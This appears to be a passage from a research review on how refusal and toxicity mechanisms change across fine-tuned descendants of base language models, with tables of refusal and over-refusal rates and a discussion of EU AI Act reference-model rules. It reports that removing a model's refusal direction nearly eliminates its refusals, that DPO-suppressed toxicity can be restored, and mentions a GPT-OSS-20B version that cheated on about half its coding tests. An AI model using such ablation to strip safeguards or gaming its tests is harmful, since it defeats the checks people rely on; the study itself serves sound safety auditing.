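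The direction for truth carried over well. On six data sets, a probe trained on Llama's base model classified the descendants' activations about as accurately as their own probes did, with differences from −2.3 to +3.8 percentage points. Steering a descendant with the base model's direction also changed its true-or-false answers about as much as steering with its own. However, the researchers measured this direction at the token where the model was about to answer "TRUE" or "FALSE", so the direction may partly represent the expected answer rather than the truth, the ambiguity that Jayabahu demonstrated.

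Refusal carried over much less well. Du and colleagues computed refusal directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. The base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity with those of its descendants. They then tested the directions on 100 new prompts of each kind. The table shows the share of requests that the Llama models refused.

| Request and intervention | Base | SFT | Instruction-tuned |
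|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no intervention | 21% | 99% | 98% |
| Harmful, own direction removed | 17% | 79% | 1% |
| Harmful, base direction removed | 17% | 99% | 95% |
| Harmless, no intervention | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmless, own direction added | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless, base direction added | 59% | 85% | 8% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect on the instruction-tuned model. In the SFT model, removing the base direction changed nothing, but adding it made the model refuse 85% of harmless requests, so some later part of the model still responded to it. The SFT model refused 79% of harmful requests even with its own direction removed, which suggests that its refusals do not depend on a single direction.

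Du and colleagues report similar results for Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, which come from the two families in which Kissane and colleagues found that the chat model's direction controls the base model's refusals. These findings are compatible because a direction can transfer from the chat model to the base model without transferring back. Suppose one number in the activation represents recognised harm and another triggers refusal. In the base model, harmful and harmless prompts differ by 3 in the first number and 0.5 in the second, because the model recognises harm but rarely refuses. In the chat model, they differ by 3 and 6.

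Adding the chat direction to the base model raises the refusal number by 6, which may be enough to trigger a refusal. Adding the base direction to the chat model raises it by only 0.5, and removing the base direction from the chat model still leaves about 5.35 of the 6. A probe that reads only the first number would work equally well on both models. Nobody has shown that this happens in Llama, but it would explain how the probe results and the refusal results can both be right.

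Measurements of the same pair of models can therefore look contradictory. Tsatsos found that the safety direction turned by only 24 degrees (a cosine of 0.91) between Llama 3.1 8B and its instruction-tuned version. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of raw text, while Du and colleagues searched for the layer and token position where a direction had the most effect on refusals. If that search picked different layers in the two models, the mismatch could also have lowered the cosine that Du and colleagues measured.

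### Three ways to train refusal

Nguyen and colleagues asked whether the training method changes how a model refuses. They trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B separately with ordinary SFT, *reasoning-augmented SFT* and ORPO. In reasoning-augmented SFT, the example responses first explain why the request is safe or harmful. ORPO is a preference method that trains the model on preferred responses while making them more likely relative to rejected ones.

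Harmful answers were measured on WildJailbreak, which contains disguised harmful requests, and StrongREJECT, which contains both direct and disguised ones. Another model, Llama Guard 3, classified each answer as harmful or not. Unnecessary refusals were measured by searching the replies to XSTest's 250 safe prompts for typical refusal phrases.

| Model | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | Safe prompts refused, XSTest |
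|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama, SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama, reasoning SFT | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama, ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma, base | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemma, SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma, reasoning SFT | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma, ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3, base | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3, SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
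| Qwen3, reasoning SFT | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3, ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

On StrongREJECT, the three Llama descendants gave harmful answers to between 1.2% and 34.3% of requests, so testing one model would be a poor guide to others from the same base. Results also vary by test. Reasoning-augmented SFT reduced Llama's harmful answers far more than ordinary SFT did on StrongREJECT, but the two methods performed almost equally on WildJailbreak.

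Models that refused more safe prompts were not always better at refusing harmful ones. In every family, the SFT model refused more safe prompts than the ORPO model but also gave more harmful answers. Gemma's reasoning-augmented model refused almost no safe prompts, yet gave fewer harmful answers than the Gemma SFT model.

ORPO's advantage may come partly from its data. The two kinds of SFT used the same 16,000 ordinary instructions and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety data set. ORPO needs a rejected response for every prompt, so Nguyen and colleagues built a separate set of 11,179 BeaverTails prompts for it, although the paper describes the training data as fixed. The ORPO models were trained on nearly three times as many safety prompts and apparently no ordinary instructions, which could account for much of the drop in harmful answers.

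The reasoning-augmented models are a kind of reasoning-distilled model, because GPT-4o wrote the reasoning they learned from. But that reasoning was about whether requests were safe. DeepSeek's distilled models learned mostly from reasoning about other subjects, so their refusal rates could be very different.

Nguyen and colleagues also excluded *online* RL, such as RLHF and GRPO, because its training data changes as the model learns, which would have made the comparison less controlled. Their table therefore doesn't show how often an RL-tuned model refuses. RL can also create unwanted behaviour that was rare before, as with the version of GPT-OSS-20B that cheated on about half of its coding tests. An auditor needs to measure both refusal and harmful compliance again after either kind of reasoning training.

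### Different directions and different components

Nguyen and colleagues compared how the nine trained models refuse by computing refusal directions from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. Each training method moved the direction away from the base model's. In all three model families, the SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than to the reasoning-augmented SFT direction. In Gemma's later layers, for example, the cosine similarity between the SFT and ORPO directions fell only from 0.80 to 0.72.

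Resampling the prompts mostly gave cosines above 0.9 between versions of the same direction, so the choice of prompts doesn't explain the pattern. But there was only one training run for each method and base model, so it is unknown how much the direction varies between runs. If all three pairs of methods were equally likely to be the closest, the same pair would be closest in all three families one time in nine. The pattern is suggestive but far from certain.

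Reasoning could also explain part of the difference. Gemma's and Qwen's reasoning-augmented models start every reply by reasoning, whether or not the request is harmful. The position just before the reply therefore leads into reasoning rather than refusal, so a direction measured there might contain less of the refusal signal. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama's reasoning-augmented model often refused direct harmful requests without visible reasoning, and its direction still differed from the others.

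Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the components that cause refusals. They ran a model on a harmful prompt, replaced one component's activation with the one from a harmless prompt, and compared the model's preference for refusing (its score for a typical refusal token minus its score for a typical compliance token):

effect = (preference after replacement − preference on harmful prompt) ÷ (preference on harmless prompt − preference on harmful prompt)

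An effect of 1 means the replacement makes the model respond as it would to the harmless prompt, and 0 means the replacement changes nothing. A negative effect means the replacement makes refusal more likely, so the component had been suppressing refusal.

In Llama, the most important component after SFT was an attention head in layer 30 that suppressed refusal, with an effect of −0.33. After reasoning-augmented SFT, the most important was the MLP in layer 31, which promoted refusal with an effect of 0.90. After ORPO, the effects were spread over several MLPs. In Gemma, the components tested after SFT and ORPO all promoted refusal by similar amounts, from 0.24 to 0.47. After reasoning-augmented SFT, one MLP suppressed refusal (−0.44) and another promoted it (0.25).

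The paper concludes that reasoning-augmented SFT produces a distinct kind of refusal circuit, largely regardless of architecture. The evidence is mixed. These circuits rely mainly on MLPs in Llama, Gemma and Qwen, but so do Qwen's circuits after SFT and ORPO. The main MLP also promotes refusal in Llama but suppresses it in Gemma and Qwen.

Some of the rankings are also unstable. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts, the new component rankings correlated with the originals at an average of 0.93 for Gemma's reasoning-augmented model, but only 0.45 after SFT and 0.39 after ORPO. Two identical runs of the Gemma ORPO model also gave different decisions on 18 of 256 harmless prompts. An auditor could therefore mistake noise for a change in mechanism. But the large differences in Llama suggest that two models can both refuse while relying on different components. If so, a tool that monitors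 one component would need to be rechecked after each kind of training.

### The claimed trade-off

Nguyen and colleagues argue that safe refusal should have three properties. It should not depend on a few fragile components, the model should not lose other abilities as it becomes safer, and developers should be able to correct refusal behaviour with small, local changes. None of their nine models had all three, and they call this a *trilemma*.

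They tested the second property by adding a refusal direction and measuring accuracy on 200 general knowledge questions. In Llama, adding the direction at a strength of 5 cut the SFT model's accuracy from 35.5% to 16.5%, and a strength of 10 cut it to zero. In Gemma's reasoning-augmented model, a strength of 20 in layers 22 to 26 cut harmful answers from 36.0% to 17.2% with almost no loss of accuracy. The same strength in later layers, where replacing activations had the most effect, reduced harmful answers by only about 5 percentage points. Steering worked better where the refusal direction was large than where the model seemed to produce the refusal.

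In tests of the third property, steering single attention heads made Llama's SFT model repeat one word and had little useful effect in Gemma. But steering whole layers of Gemma's ORPO model cut its refusals of safe prompts from 31.6% to 20.4%, while harmful answers rose only from 3.2% to 4.0% and accuracy did not change. Whether the ORPO model can be corrected locally therefore depends on whether steering whole layers counts as a local change.

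The experiment shows only that none of the three training methods tested produced all three properties in models with 8 or 9 billion weights. This is a weaker result than a trilemma, which normally means that having all three is impossible. The paper sets no numerical threshold for any of the properties and gives no argument that improving one must weaken another. Another method, or a combination of reasoning and preference training, might achieve all three.

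### What DPO does to toxic language

Earlier work on toxic language asked whether preference optimisation removes an unwanted ability or only stops the model from using it. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. They used the fact that an MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one for each neuron:

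MLP output = Σ mᵢvᵢ

The vector vᵢ is stored in the weights, and the strength mᵢ depends on the input. Lee and colleagues trained a probe to detect toxic comments and selected the 128 neurons whose vectors were closest in direction to the probe's. Several of these vectors made insults or swear words more likely.

They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. Its average toxicity score on prompts designed to provoke toxic text fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic vectors hardly changed (their cosine similarity to the originals was above 0.99). But the neurons were less active, because small changes throughout the network had shifted the residual stream away from the activations that trigger them. The researchers concluded that DPO had bypassed the ability to produce toxic text without removing it, and they could bring the toxic behaviour back.

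Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that DPO works only partly by quietening toxic neurons. They applied DPO to GPT-2 medium, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B. Then, in each original model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO and left everything else unchanged. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma.

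The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of them moved the model away from toxicity and the others moved it towards toxicity, for a small net reduction. When Yang and colleagues copied only the shifts away from toxicity, toxicity fell more than under DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral, and slightly less in Llama and Gemma. This test is weaker than it sounds, because they had chosen more than half of all neurons for having shifted in the right direction. Copying the shifts also slightly reduced the quality of ordinary text on one of their two measures.

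Both studies found that the toxic vectors survive DPO, so finding them in a descendant does not show that the model will produce toxic text. Based on the later results, an auditor who checks only a short list of toxic neurons would miss most of what makes the model less toxic.

### When an evaluation of one model can stand for another

European rules already allow a provider to rely partly on a similar model's assessment. The European Union's AI Act has extra obligations for general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, such as the risk of enabling large cyberattacks. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet these obligations. The Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed there would be about 5 to 15.

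Most of the models in these experiments are probably too small to be covered by the EU AI Act's rules on systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per active weight per token. R1's base model has 37 billion active weights and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or a third of the threshold. The distilled models took less.

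For covered models, the chapter lets a provider treat a new model as a "similarly safe or safer model" by comparing it with a *safe reference model*. The comparison is separate for each systemic risk. A reference model has to meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
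- The provider knows enough about its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safety measures. The chapter assumes this for the provider's own models, and for others if the provider has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three conditions of its own:

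- The provider does not foresee a materially different way for the risk to arise.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The provider may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- There are no known differences in capabilities, tendencies or safety measures that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk, and no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

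The provider must leave a safety margin for measurement error and missing information, and justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office. In return, it does not need to have independent outside evaluators test the new model for that risk, or give them free access to the model after release. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the provider can also skip the report updates that the chapter otherwise requires every six months for the provider's most capable models. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

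A shared base model is not enough to meet these conditions. In experiments by Runwal and colleagues, RL raised Llama's score on difficult science questions from 21% to 36%, although CKA stayed above 0.999. A covered model that improved this much would probably fail the benchmark condition, whatever its similarity score. The chapter also lists further post-training as something that can materially change a model's capabilities or tendencies. If it does, the provider has to update its report. If the provider changed the model deliberately, it has to finish the update and a full risk assessment before releasing the changed version.

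The last condition covers refusal, because the chapter gives training a model to refuse certain requests as an example of a safety measure. But the condition covers only *known* differences, and the required benchmarks measure abilities. A descendant with the same abilities but weaker refusals could therefore pass the benchmarks, and the provider might not know about the weakness unless it had also tested refusals.

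None of the conditions requires comparing activations, features or circuits. Elsewhere, the chapter asks providers to give evaluation teams access to "model activations, gradients, logits" and other technical details as appropriate. Evaluators could use that access to look for a change in how a descendant refuses, and evidence of a weaker refusal mechanism could count as a known difference. But a high similarity score or a working harm probe would not by itself satisfy any of the conditions.
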